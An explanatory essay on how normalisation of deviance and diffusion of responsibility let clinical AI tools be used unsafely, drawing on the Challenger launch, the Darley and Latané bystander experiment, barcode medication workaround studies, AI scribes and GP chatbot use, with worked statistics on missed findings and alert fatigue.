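# Normalisation of deviance and diffusion of responsibility in clinical AI deployment

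## The two patterns and the hospital setting

Normalisation of deviance occurs when people repeatedly depart from a safety standard without visible harm and gradually come to treat the departure as normal practice. Diffusion of responsibility occurs when each party feels less duty to act because others could also act. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the first concept while studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested the second in a laboratory in 1968. Both patterns also apply to hospitals that use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, predict which patients will get worse or draft clinical notes. They explain much of how a hospital can end up using such a tool unsafely even though everyone involved is competent and means well.

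### The path of one chest scan

Suppose a doctor orders a chest CT scan at a hospital that has bought an AI tool to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. A radiographer picks a protocol (a set of scanner settings) and runs the scan. The scanner produces a few hundred images, each with a header, a block of data that includes the body part, protocol name and slice thickness.

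The images go to PACS, the picture archiving and communication system, which stores scans and shows them to radiologists. Routing software checks each scan's headers against a list of rules and sends a copy to the AI tool if they match. If somebody renames the protocol on the scanner, the rule may stop matching, and then the tool never receives the scan, even though nothing has crashed. The radiologist sees a scan without a flag, which can look just like one the tool has processed and found clear.

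When the scan does arrive, the tool scores it and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The threshold sets the trade-off between sensitivity, the share of diseased cases the tool flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases it leaves unflagged. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients have a clot, and sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The tool flags 45 of the 50 and misses 5. It also flags 95 of the 950 healthy patients, so about two in three flags are wrong even though the tool is working as specified.

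The flag goes back to PACS, often moving the scan up the radiologist's list. The radiologist reads the images, dictates a report and signs it. In principle this reading catches the five missed clots, but it is less likely to do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, including its omissions, with less checking than it deserves. By signing, the radiologist vouches for the findings in the report, but can't vouch for the routing rule or the software version, which radiologists usually can't inspect.

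Four parties look after this path. The radiology department sets the scan protocols, decides how its doctors use the flags and is normally the first to see a wrong one. Hospital IT runs the servers, PACS and the routing rules; its staff can see that the tool is running but not whether its answers are right. The vendor, the company that makes or supplies the tool, trains the model and releases new versions. It also defines the intended use, meaning the patients, images and purposes for which a regulator has cleared or approved the device. After selling a device, the vendor has a legal duty to track its safety, known as post-market surveillance. A governance committee, typically of doctors, managers and IT staff, approves the tool and should decide who checks it afterwards. This post-deployment monitoring is the responsibility of the deployer, the hospital or other organisation that puts the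 tool into clinical use. The English NHS adds a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained to assess and sign off the risks of digital systems.

Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the tool starts missing clots on images from it. This is drift, a change in performance after deployment caused by changes in patients, equipment, software or use. Radiologists see the missed clots one at a time, if they notice them at all. IT knows when the scanner arrived, the vendor knows which scanners produced its training images, and the committee can switch the tool off. It's not obvious who should put this information together.

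Two other kinds of tool raise similar problems. A deterioration score combines vital signs, laboratory results and other records to estimate the risk that a patient on a ward will soon become seriously ill. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician is supposed to check before signing.

### The Challenger launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, past the two rubber O-rings meant to seal it.

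Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch those rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that the two organisations increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable as more of it turned up. During the first nine flights, inspectors found one such problem in the joints between booster segments. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half the missions had one. After one 1985 mission, the erosion in a different joint measured 0.171 inches, where engineers had predicted a maximum of 0.070. NASA put a formal constraint on the next launches, but the booster project manager waived it before each one.

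All this looks like recklessness, and Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster* that she at first took it for misconduct but changed her mind after studying the archive. She closely studied the three most controversial apparent rule violations and found that all three actions had complied with NASA's rules. A waiver, for example, was a signed document that followed an extra engineering review. Working from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, she reconstructed a sequence that repeated launch after launch. Engineers found damage, treated it as a sign of possible danger, analysed it and then reclassified it as an "acceptable risk". The first acceptance set a numerical standard, and once a flight had returned safely under that standard, it served as a precedent for flying with damage again.

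The sequence continued even as the damage worsened. This was because a fix sometimes seemed to work, since several flights without damage followed, and at other times the damage had a cause that looked unlikely to recur. By the time damage was frequent, people were used to it.

### Four ingredients

Vaughan's explanation in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) has three parts: the booster team's shared belief that the risk was acceptable, a wider engineering culture in which trading safety against cost and schedule was ordinary work, and structural secrecy. A newer version, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026), has four: production pressure, false assurance from prior success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. The four-part version is easier to apply to a hospital,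 but it leaves out some of Vaughan's account of how a team forms its beliefs.

Production pressure at NASA arose because the agency had sold the shuttle to Congress as a vehicle that would fly often and largely pay for itself. The pressure hurried people and also affected what they focused on. One booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more of his day on parachute trouble than on the joints, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster in the sea. Until the accident, eroded O-rings had cost NASA very little.

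It is a mistake to treat past success as proof of safety. When a shuttle lands with a partly burned seal, engineers learn that this much damage was survivable on that day and at that temperature, but not how much margin was left. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the practice to Russian roulette. Vaughan thinks the comparison is unfair because the engineers based each decision on calculations and tests, not just luck. She is probably right about what they believed, but in their calculations they assumed they understood the damage, and each safe return made that assumption harder to question.

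Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's division of labour and layers of management keep people from understanding what goes on elsewhere in it, even when no one is hiding anything. Before each launch, engineers at the lowest level of review spent a day arguing over thick packets of charts. By the top level, the review was down to two pages and ten minutes. The night before the Challenger launch, 34 people at three sites held a teleconference because the forecast was unusually cold, and the contractor's engineers advised against flying. The contractor's staff then left the line to confer, and their managers reversed the advice. People at the other two sites didn't know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people at those sites had been expecting a halt.

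Independent oversight had meanwhile weakened. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the safety and quality workforce at the Marshall centre, which managed the boosters, shrank as the number of flights grew. The centre's quality director reported to the head of the directorate developing the hardware. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. The data on O-ring damage were on file, but no one had analysed them for trends. The quality director said afterwards that the trend would have been obvious once the data were assembled.

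This can happen without anyone of bad character breaking the rules. The engineers who opposed the launch had themselves described the damage as acceptable in earlier charts. Vaughan contrasts them with the "amoral calculator", a manager who weighs the penalty for breaking a rule against the profit. She concludes that threats of punishment do little to deter people who think they're following the rules.

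Vaughan's summary that "no rules were violated" may go too far. The commission found that Marshall hadn't told the next level of management about launch constraints, as project offices were required to do. It also published a 1979 memo in which a Marshall engineer called the contractor's position on the joint completely unacceptable. But Vaughan's main finding doesn't depend on her summary being right. Most of the dangerous decisions went through formal review, with paperwork and signatures, and the review didn't stop them.

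### From NASA to the ward

The medical ethicist Banja (2010) applied the idea to healthcare in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, arguing that many serious medical errors grow out of departures from standards that a whole unit has come to practise or condone. In one of his examples, nurses in a neonatal unit had to discard any leftover drug in front of a second nurse, who entered her own password to confirm that she had watched. The nurses were busy, and offended at the suggestion that they might steal drugs, so they shared their passwords. In another case, an anaesthetist switched off a ventilator, meaning to pause it for a few seconds while a surgeon took an X-ray, but it stayed off and the patient died. Someone had earlier silenced the alarms indefinitely, possibly because the beeping annoyed people.

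Banja gives seven reasons why such habits take hold:

- the rule seems stupid or inefficient
- staff don't know the rule or its purpose
- new technology disrupts the way people work
- breaking the rule seems better for the patient
- people think the rule isn't meant for them
- colleagues are afraid to speak up
- managers water down bad news on its way to the top

He adds that malice is almost never among the reasons.

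Banja mostly uses "deviance" to mean breaking a known rule, whereas the NASA engineers in Vaughan's account were following their rules. This difference matters for AI. A radiologist who skips a required check of the AI's output fits Banja's version, while a committee that renews a tool's approval every year because nobody has reported an incident fits Vaughan's. An audit that only checks whether people followed procedure will pass the committee.

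Other writers have found the pattern in many parts of healthcare. Al-Gholmy, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Out of this world*, give the examples of surgical checklists that teams treat as a tick-box exercise and patients on trolleys in emergency department corridors. In *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, an interview study of hospital staff, one participant described a clinician who had found the hospital's process for obtaining blood for transfusion oddly loose when he arrived, but who said that after a while you just accept it. The worst cases come from public inquiries. Wiig, Calderwood and O’Hara (2024), in *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, interpret the Bristol children's heart surgery scandal as an example of the pattern. Several people raised concerns, nobody acted on them, and 30 to 35 children died between 1991 and 1995.

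This evidence shows how deviance becomes normal better than it shows how often that happens. Banja argues from cases, several of which colleagues had told him about. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2022) collected research on high-risk industries, and Barkett and colleagues cite a thirty-three-study review that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But researchers tend to study normalised deviance where something has already gone wrong, and nobody has counted the units that tolerated a small departure for years without harm.

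### The seizure experiment

The early evidence for the second pattern, diffusion of responsibility, is cleaner because it comes from an experiment. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) studied why witnesses to an emergency sometimes do nothing. The study was prompted by the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 neighbours had supposedly watched without helping (later research found that story badly exaggerated). They put each student alone in a room with a headset and a microphone, for a conversation they described as a discussion of the personal problems of college life. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what the other listeners were doing.

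The experimenters varied how many other people the student believed were listening and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

| Others the student believed were listening | Students tested | Reported before the victim's voice cut off | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

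Darley and Latané suggested three reasons why bystanders may not help. The duty to help is spread across everyone present, the blame for not helping is spread in the same way, and each person can suppose that somebody else has already acted. The students who didn't help don't seem to have been callous, since many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right.

The victim needs only one person to help. If each of *n* listeners has a probability *p* of helping by a given moment, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With the rates from the table, this chance is 85% for a single listener, about 86% for two and about 84% for five. Extra listeners therefore barely changed the victim's chance of getting help by the end of the seizure, but they delayed that help. At 45 seconds, the chance was about 50% with one listener and zero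 with five.

These were small groups of students in one odd situation, and later work has qualified the findings. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled the experiments in a meta-analysis covering more than 7,000 participants. The bystander effect held on average, but it was smaller when the emergency was plainly dangerous, probably because danger is easy to recognise and people expect to need each other's help. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security camera footage of 219 real street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in in about nine out of ten conflicts, and this was more likely when more people were present.

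More bystanders do not always mean less help. The effect is strongest when the trouble is ambiguous and, in the original intercom experiment, when people can't see what the others are doing. Clinical AI looks more like that experiment than like an emergency on the street. A slight decline in a tool's performance is not obvious, and the people who might notice it work in different offices and, in the vendor's case, for a different company. This comparison is an inference from the studies' conditions, since none of them tested hospital departments. Hospitals can also assign a job to a named person in advance, which the students in the experiment could not do.

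### How each pattern feeds the other

Latané and Darley later broke helping down into steps. As EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* summarises them, a bystander has to notice the event, then interpret it as an emergency, and then decide that they are responsible for acting. Normalisation of deviance blocks the second step and sometimes the first, while diffusion of responsibility blocks the third.

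In the new scanner example, a radiologist notices that the tool is missing clots and assumes that IT has reported it. IT has no error messages, the vendor has had no complaint, and the committee, which meets every few months, has no incident on its agenda. The fault persists because nobody has taken responsibility for it. Meanwhile, the radiologists learn to ignore the tool on scans from that machine, and they tell new trainees to do the same. A year later, a newcomer who asks about the fault hears that the tool has always been like that. By then, staff no longer see the fault as something to report, so nobody asks who should report it.

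Senior people can't easily interrupt this process. According to Vaughan's summary, a congressional committee that investigated the Challenger disaster concluded that administrators and regulators knew only what the working engineers told them. A hospital committee that waits for incident reports likewise knows only what staff report.

Even after a disaster, a job that nobody was doing may still not be assigned to anyone. In *Adverse Moral Selection*, Nikolic (2026) describes a resuscitation that fails because nobody ordered a supply. The doctor in charge feels responsible for the death for days, while the colleague who should have placed the order shows no sign of feeling involved. Nikolic offers the untested conjecture that people feel responsible according to their role rather than what they did or failed to do. If this holds for AI, the radiologist who signed the report will feel responsible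 for a missed clot, while whoever renamed the scanner protocol may never hear about it.

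## How workarounds become standard practice

A workaround is an informal way of getting work done that bypasses a prescribed step or a fault in a system. Radiologists adopt one when they learn to ignore a clot-detection tool on scans from one machine. Workarounds usually begin with one person solving a real problem. Some become the way everyone works, and by then few people think of them as departures from the rules. The best measurements of this come from studies of barcode scanners, an older technology than AI, which hospitals introduced to stop nurses giving patients the wrong drugs.

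### From quick fix to normal method

With a barcode system, a nurse scans the drug packet and the patient's wristband, and a computer checks both against the doctor's order. If the patient, drug, dose or time doesn't match, the computer gives an alert. The nurse can then correct the mistake, or override the alert and record a reason. A workaround can replace part of this procedure in six steps:

1. The tool gets in the way. The computer sits on a cart that won't fit into the patient's room, or the wristband is wet and won't scan.
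2. Somebody finds a quick fix. A nurse prints a spare copy of the patient's barcode and sticks it to the door frame.
3. The fix saves time and nobody comes to harm, so the nurse uses it again, even for patients whose wristbands scan perfectly well.
4. Colleagues on the ward copy it.
5. New staff learn it from those colleagues as the normal method.
6. The written procedure stops describing the work. It still tells nurses to scan the wristband, and managers who read it assume that they do.

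Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, found spare barcodes on door frames, clipboards, supply cupboards and nurses' belt rings, and some nurses wore several on one sleeve. The later steps by which a workaround becomes standard practice are harder to document because they happen gradually, and their order here is partly an inference. But Koppel and colleagues suspected that some old workarounds had already become "best practices", in which case their observers would not have counted them. Managers can contribute to this process. Bakhtiari's short opinion piece *Lessons from the Titan submersible* (2023) warns radiation oncology departments about leaders who excuse a deviation because "nothing has happened so far" or because it works elsewhere.

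### Fifteen workarounds and 31 causes

Koppel and colleagues studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed a month of override records from four of the hospitals. They found 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff skipped a step, such as scanning the drug. In one, staff recorded a dose as given before the patient had swallowed it. In the other seven, staff changed a step or added one of their own. For example, a nurse who needed four tablets might scan one packet four times and not notice that another packet held a different dose.

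The researchers traced these habits to 31 probable causes, many of them mundane. Some parts of the hospital had no wireless connection. After a few batteries went flat, staff kept the devices charging all the time, which made the batteries fail sooner. On some drug packets, a label reminding nurses to scan the barcode covered it. Fixing any one cause would not have solved the problem, since 19 of the 31 could lead a nurse to give a drug without scanning it.

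Two of the causes are also seen with AI. Some nurses stopped reading the drug label because they trusted the scanner to catch mistakes, which is automation bias. Others thought it was the pharmacy's job to make sure drugs arrived in a form they could scan.

Nurses overrode alerts for 4.2% of the patients they charted and 10.3% of the medications. In about three-quarters of the medication overrides, the recorded reason was that the barcode wouldn't scan. Koppel and colleagues warn that these rates don't show how common workarounds were. A nurse who scans the barcode on the door frame triggers no alert, so the computer records what looks like a proper bedside check. A hospital that monitored only overrides would miss this habit, one of the riskier ones on the ward.

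Direct observation gives a much higher figure. Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018), in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, watched nurses in Dutch hospitals give 5,793 doses and saw workarounds in 66% of them. The odds of a medication error were about three times as high when the nurse had used a workaround. This doesn't prove that the workarounds caused the errors, because short staffing may well lead to more of both. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a study that identified the nurse-to-patient ratio as a possible risk factor for barcode workarounds. Still, the scanners did catch mistakes. At four of the hospitals Koppel studied, 23,828 alerts in one year apparently led staff to change what they were about to do.

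### Why the cause goes unreported

Koppel and colleagues found that hospital committees routinely discussed many of these faults and that vendors knew about many of them. A nurse's response in the minute after something goes wrong helps explain why such faults survive.

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, watched 26 nurses for 239 hours at nine hospitals, most of which they had chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. They recorded 194 failures, of which 166 were problems such as missing drugs, missing information or broken equipment. In 93% of these problems, the nurse did what was needed to continue caring for the patient and took the problem no further. The other 7% of responses drew attention to the problem, which could mean as little as telling a manager about it.

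One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen, so she took some from another unit, including extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen, and whoever was responsible for the supply heard nothing about it.

These nurses worked hard. Nine out of ten of those observed for a whole shift stayed on without pay to finish their work, for 45 minutes on average. Tucker and Edmondson attribute the nurses' silence to three things hospitals usually regard as strengths. Nursing encourages people to take personal responsibility for solving problems, and most of the nurses they interviewed about it said getting round an obstacle felt good. Efficient staffing left no time to investigate problems, and coping with avoidable failures already took 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift. "Empowerment" of front-line staff meant that managers were often not around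 to ask. In interviews, 70% of the nurses said they believed their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions on their own.

Reporting a fault could feel like an accusation. When a nurse phoned another unit to say that a colleague had sent a patient over on the wrong bed, she began by saying she didn't want to get anyone in trouble. The review *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* includes a study in which nurses avoided the duty to report errors by redefining what counted as an error. This makes a ward's incident records look better without changing its work.

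In Tucker and Edmondson's small study, which concerned linen and drugs rather than software, 91% of the problems came from a breakdown in how information or materials reached the nurse, usually from another department. AI faults often follow the same pattern. A radiologist can't repair a routing rule or retrain a model, so the easiest response is to adjust their own work and say nothing.

### Relying on a tool for patients it doesn't cover

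The UK's Royal College of Radiologists describes a case about a child's head scan in its guidance document *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). It presents the case both as a hypothetical illustration and as an anonymised clinical example, so it is safer to treat the case as a teaching example than as a confirmed event.

In the case, a busy emergency department uses an AI tool to move abnormal head CT scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The tool is intended for use only in adults, and it doesn't prioritise the scan of a child with bleeding inside the skull. The radiographer notices the abnormality but doesn't alert anyone, assuming that the tool will. Adult and child scans are in the same list, so this one doesn't stand out. The radiologist finds the bleeding several hours later.

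Nobody here decided to break a rule. Staff had come to trust the order of the list, and the radiographer relied on it instead of warning the radiologist directly. Like a bystander in Darley and Latané's account, who leaves action to other people, the radiographer left the warning to software that hadn't been cleared for use in children. A tool's intended use is a legal limit, but it protects patients only if the tool's users know what that limit is.

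That information can be hard to find. The College cites research that found suitability for children unclear for 41% of AI devices, and it tells hospitals to get written confirmation from the vendor. It also reports a 2022 warning from the American College of Radiology about an AI tool that failed to detect bleeding inside a child's skull.

### Ignoring the alerts

Staff can also work around an AI tool by switching it off or ignoring it. The closest precedent is in the barcode studies. Some nurses muted the scanners' alarms because the noise disturbed patients. The scanners beeped for almost everything, including successful scans, so staff sometimes confused a warning with a confirmation or stopped listening. Others left the computer cart in the corridor, where they couldn't see a warning that they were about to give a drug to the wrong patient.

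AI tools that produce many false flags give radiologists a similar reason to stop looking. A radiologist who has found that most of the clot tool's flags are wrong may sensibly give them less and less attention, but will then also give less attention to the flags that are right.

A habit of ignoring AI flags would be harder to see than barcode overrides, because the barcode system prompted nurses for a reason and stored it. A radiologist can dismiss an AI flag just by reading on, and unless the hospital's software prompts for a reason, nobody learns that it happened. IT can detect when a tool is switched off, but if doctors ignore one that is still running, the governance committee may go on counting it as a safeguard.

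### Chatbots for clinical letters

UK general practitioners (family doctors) have taken up chatbots quickly and with little guidance. Although this evidence does not come from hospitals, it shows how a habit can spread before anyone has written a procedure for it.

A research group has surveyed about 1,000 GPs each year through a website for doctors. In early 2024, 20% said they used generative AI in clinical practice. This rose to 25% in January 2025 (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025, *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*) and 52% in January 2026 (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026, *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*). In the latest survey, 67% of the users had used ChatGPT and 51% had written letters with AI. Only 11 doctors had mentioned letters a year earlier,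 but the 2025 questionnaire didn't offer letters as an answer, so the true increase is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The doctors were volunteers who received a shopping voucher, and they may not represent all GPs.

Using ChatGPT is a workaround only if the practice hasn't approved it. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025) describes a separate survey of more than 2,100 GPs, in which 13% used AI tools that their practice provided and 11% used tools they had found themselves. The Clinical Services Journal reported that another 4% used both. So more than half of the users relied at least partly on tools their practice hadn't supplied.

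The survey report *General practitioners' opinions of generative artificial intelligence in the UK* notes that UK rules require generative AI intended for medical purposes to be certified as a medical device. A chatbot without certification has no intended use in medicine, so no regulator has cleared it for any group of patients or any clinical task. Of the doctors who used generative AI in 2026, 28% used it to suggest possible diagnoses and 27% to suggest treatments. Other uses, such as drafting letters, may be closer to office work than to medicine.

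Many of these doctors were not breaking any local rule. In the 2025 survey, 85% said their employer hadn't encouraged them to use generative AI, 91% said their employer hadn't prohibited it, and 95% had received no employer training. About seven in ten users in both years said that AI had reduced their workload. Doctors in this position have an immediate reason to keep using AI and no written procedure to compare their habits with.

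Banning generative AI may not stop doctors from using it. Blease and colleagues found in 2025 that doctors whose employers had prohibited it were more likely to use it than other doctors. Only 35 doctors reported a ban, though, and some employers may have introduced one because their staff were already using chatbots. The result shows that some doctors use the tools despite a ban, but not that bans increase use.

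### Tidying up after AI scribes

AI scribes lead to smaller and more frequent workarounds. For *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026) collected 2,267 passages from 162 discussion threads, posted between 2023 and 2025 in four Reddit forums for clinicians. This method of studying an online community through its members' writing is called netnography.

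Many of the posters had their own routines for getting a usable note into the patient's record. One found that the scribe's copy button spoiled the formatting, but selecting the text by hand preserved it. Others cut down the account of the patient's illness because the scribe included too much. One had to go through whole notes correcting "he" and "she". Another used the scribe for only one part of the note and dictated or clicked through the rest.

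Some of these routines are good practice. Several posters said they read every note and fixed the mistakes, and one left out anything that could identify the patient. Others described shortcuts. One accepted notes unedited to save time, despite thinking that notes they dictated themselves were better. Another said every note needs careful review but doesn't always get it, and a third blamed a system that rewards productivity above everything else.

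The study by Atiku and colleagues is useful mainly as a catalogue of these habits, because anonymous posts can't show how common the habits are or whether they have hurt anyone. The researchers couldn't confirm that the posters were clinicians, and they searched for words such as "error" and "hallucination", which would turn up more complaints than praise.

A doctor who pastes an AI scribe's draft into the record and corrects it there solves the problem for that patient, much as borrowing linen from another unit solves an immediate shortage. Unless the doctor also reports the mistake, or the software sends the correction back, the vendor doesn't find out and the next doctor has to catch the same error. The routine can also fail without warning when the vendor changes the software. One poster said a formatting change had made a scribe unusable.

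### A shortcut that designers can anticipate

Designers can ask how people will work around a tool before it reaches the ward. For *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024), Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues interviewed 15 people involved in clinical care early in the design of an AI tool for feeding tubes. Staff pass these tubes through the nose into the stomach and often check their position with a chest X-ray. Up to 3% of tubes end up in the airways, and up to 40% of those cases lead to complications. Feeding a patient through a misplaced tube can be fatal.

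When a patient needs food or medication and the radiologist's report hasn't arrived, staff may start the feed because the AI tool indicates that the tube is in the right place. If this goes well the first hundred times, waiting for the report may begin to seem unnecessary. Yet in an earlier experiment that Thieme and colleagues describe, five clinicians looking at 335 X-rays made the right feeding decision 69% of the time alone and 78% of the time with AI, so more than one decision in five was still wrong with the tool.

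Thieme and colleagues recommend building AI into the checks that staff already carry out, instead of having them verify it separately. The barcode evidence supports this. Nurses tended to skip steps that interrupted their work, and a separate instruction to "check the AI" could easily become another step they skip.

### When a workaround is the safer choice

Researchers in resilience engineering, which studies how people keep complex systems working under changing conditions, would object to treating all workarounds as deviance. Erik Hollnagel and others argue that no written procedure can cover every situation, and that hospitals are safe largely because staff adapt to the circumstances. If they are right, forcing staff to follow every procedure exactly would make a hospital more dangerous.

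Koppel and colleagues accept that a workaround can be beneficial, neutral or dangerous, and they found no malice behind any of those they studied. A nurse who gives an urgently needed drug without scanning it is probably making the right choice, and so is a radiologist who ignores a clot-detection tool on scans from a machine that the tool can't read properly. In both cases, following the procedure might do more harm.

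In the Dutch study, errors were more common when nurses used workarounds, which suggests that workarounds are not generally harmless. But an average over thousands of doses could hide individual workarounds that helped, and neither barcode study counted the patients who were better off because a nurse had ignored the procedure.

The objection is more convincing about single decisions than about habits. A nurse who skips a scan because of an emergency can go back to scanning afterwards, but a barcode on the door frame stays there on quiet days too. A private workaround also protects only the patients of clinicians who know about it. A radiologist who has learned to distrust the clot tool on one machine won't be misled by its errors there, but a colleague covering the night shift may be.

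Resilience research is therefore a good reason for hospitals not to punish staff who adapt, but it doesn't justify leaving the adaptations unreported. The nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study could have borrowed the linen and also told the supply department that it had run out. Similarly, a radiologist using an AI tool can ignore its bad flags today and also report the scanner that causes them.

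### Telling a useful adaptation from a dangerous habit

A hospital can judge a workaround by asking four questions about it:

- **Is it visible?** People outside the group that uses it should be able to find out about it. Anyone walking past can see a barcode on a door frame, but a manager reading the scanning records can't. A doctor's use of a personal ChatGPT account may be invisible to the whole practice.
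- **Has anyone assessed its risk?** Someone should have asked which patients it could harm and what protection it removes. "We've never had a problem" isn't an assessment. Hospitals often lack a proper assessment even for tools they have formally bought.
- **Can staff reverse it?** They can take down a spare barcode in seconds. But a doctor who has pasted a patient's details into an outside company's chatbot may not be able to get them back, and a department whose radiographers have stopped phoning radiologists about urgent scans will need time to rebuild the habit.
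- **Does anyone review it?** A named person should check from time to time whether the original reason still applies. Otherwise staff may go on ignoring a tool long after the vendor has fixed it.

The department in the child's head scan case did reasonably well by these standards. It reported the event, discussed it at governance meetings and kept the AI tool for adults. It then changed its reporting system so that every child's head CT goes to the top of the list, whether or not it looks abnormal. Staff can see this rule and switch it off. But a child's normal scan can now push an urgent adult scan down the list, and somebody should check how often that happens. The College's account doesn't mention such a check or a date for reviewing the rule.

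If a workaround passes all four tests, the hospital should write it into the procedure, so that new staff learn the reason along with the method. If it fails any of them, telling people to follow the old rule may achieve little. At the hospitals Koppel and colleagues studied, changes to the software and hospital policy reduced several workarounds. The researchers concluded that following a policy should almost always be easier than working around it.

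## Why AI errors stay out of sight and come to be tolerated

People keep up a risky habit when they see no harm come of it. With an AI tool, they may not see the harm even when it happens, because misses are harder to notice than false alarms. When the tool wrongly flags a clot, the alert reaches the radiologist within minutes, and the radiologist opens the scan and finds no clot. There is no alert for a clot the tool misses. If the radiologist overlooks it too, the patient goes home, and the error comes to light only if something later makes a doctor look back at the scan, perhaps weeks afterwards at another hospital. Nobody finds out if the patient recovers without treatment, or dies of the clot and the death is blamed on another illness.

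### What a department sees of its tool's errors

Suppose a hospital runs its clot-detection tool on scans from 1,000 patients, 150 of whom have a clot. The tool has a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.86. It flags 132 of the clots and misses 18. It also flags 119 of the 850 patients without a clot, so only 53% of its flags are correct.

That percentage depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common clots are among the patients scanned. If doctors start ordering scans for people at lower risk, and only 5% of them have a clot, the same tool gives 44 correct flags and 133 false ones, so only a quarter of its flags are right. Radiologists could reasonably feel that the software has got worse, even though it hasn't changed.

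The number of the tool's 18 missed clots that go undetected depends on the radiologists. If they catch 90% of them, about 2 patients are missed by both. If they catch 60%, it's about 7. At 20 scans a day, the radiologists deal with two or three false alarms every day. Nothing alerts them when they and the tool both miss a patient, which happens about once every four weeks if checking is good and once a week if it's poor.

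Careful checking also brings few rewards, because a radiologist who searches every unflagged scan will nearly always find that the tool was right. Of the 749 scans the tool leaves unflagged, only one in 42 contains a clot.

Worse, the tool appears more sensitive when radiologists check its work less thoroughly. Without a separate audit, a department knows only about the misses that its radiologists catch. If they catch 90% of the misses, they will find about 16, and the department would estimate the tool's sensitivity at 89%. If they catch 60%, they will find about 11, and the estimate rises to 92%. If they stopped looking at unflagged scans, the estimate would be 100%.

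### Alert fatigue

The nurses who stopped paying attention to their barcode scanners' alerts had alert fatigue, the tendency to respond less and less to alerts when most of them don't matter. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug-safety warnings in prescribing software and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of them. Many of those overrides were probably justified.

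False alarms can also lead staff to underestimate the risk of misses. The tool produced the 119 false alarms and the 18 misses at the same setting, but staff who see it flag harmless shadows every day may conclude that it errs on the side of caution and would surely flag a real clot.

Hospitals have good reason to reduce false alarms, and the easiest way is to raise the tool's threshold. Suppose that this raises the specificity in the example to 0.95 and lowers the sensitivity to 0.80. False alarms drop from 119 to about 43, and missed clots rise from 18 to 30. Everyone in the reading room will notice the drop in false alarms, but they may not notice the additional missed clots. The change could still be worth making if radiologists pay more attention to flags they trust. But a hospital that sets its threshold in response to complaints will tend to set it too high, because almost all the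 complaints will be about false alarms.

### How little silence proves

NASA's engineers could examine the burnt O-rings after each flight, but a team that takes a shortcut with an AI tool may have no evidence of its effects other than a lack of complaints.

Suppose that a shortcut, such as skimming the scans the tool hasn't flagged, harms 1 patient in 1,000. If each use is independent of the others, a team that takes the shortcut 500 times has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of harming no one.

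Staff also have to recognise a harm before they can learn from it. If we assume they recognise only a fifth of harms, they would see an average of one in every 5,000 uses, and the chance of seeing none in 500 uses rises to about 90%. *From model failure to system harm* (2026), a paper on healthcare AI safety, notes that the literature has no single estimate of AI-related harm based on a known number of uses.

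| Uses of the shortcut | Chance that it harms nobody | Chance that staff recognise no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 98% |
| 500 | 61% | 90% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 55% |

A clean record is therefore only weak evidence that the shortcut is safe. A doctor might start out thinking it equally likely that the shortcut is harmless and that it harms 1 patient in 1,000. If only one in five harms is recognised, then after 500 uses with no recognised harm she should be only about 52.5% sure that it's harmless. Most people would be far more confident.

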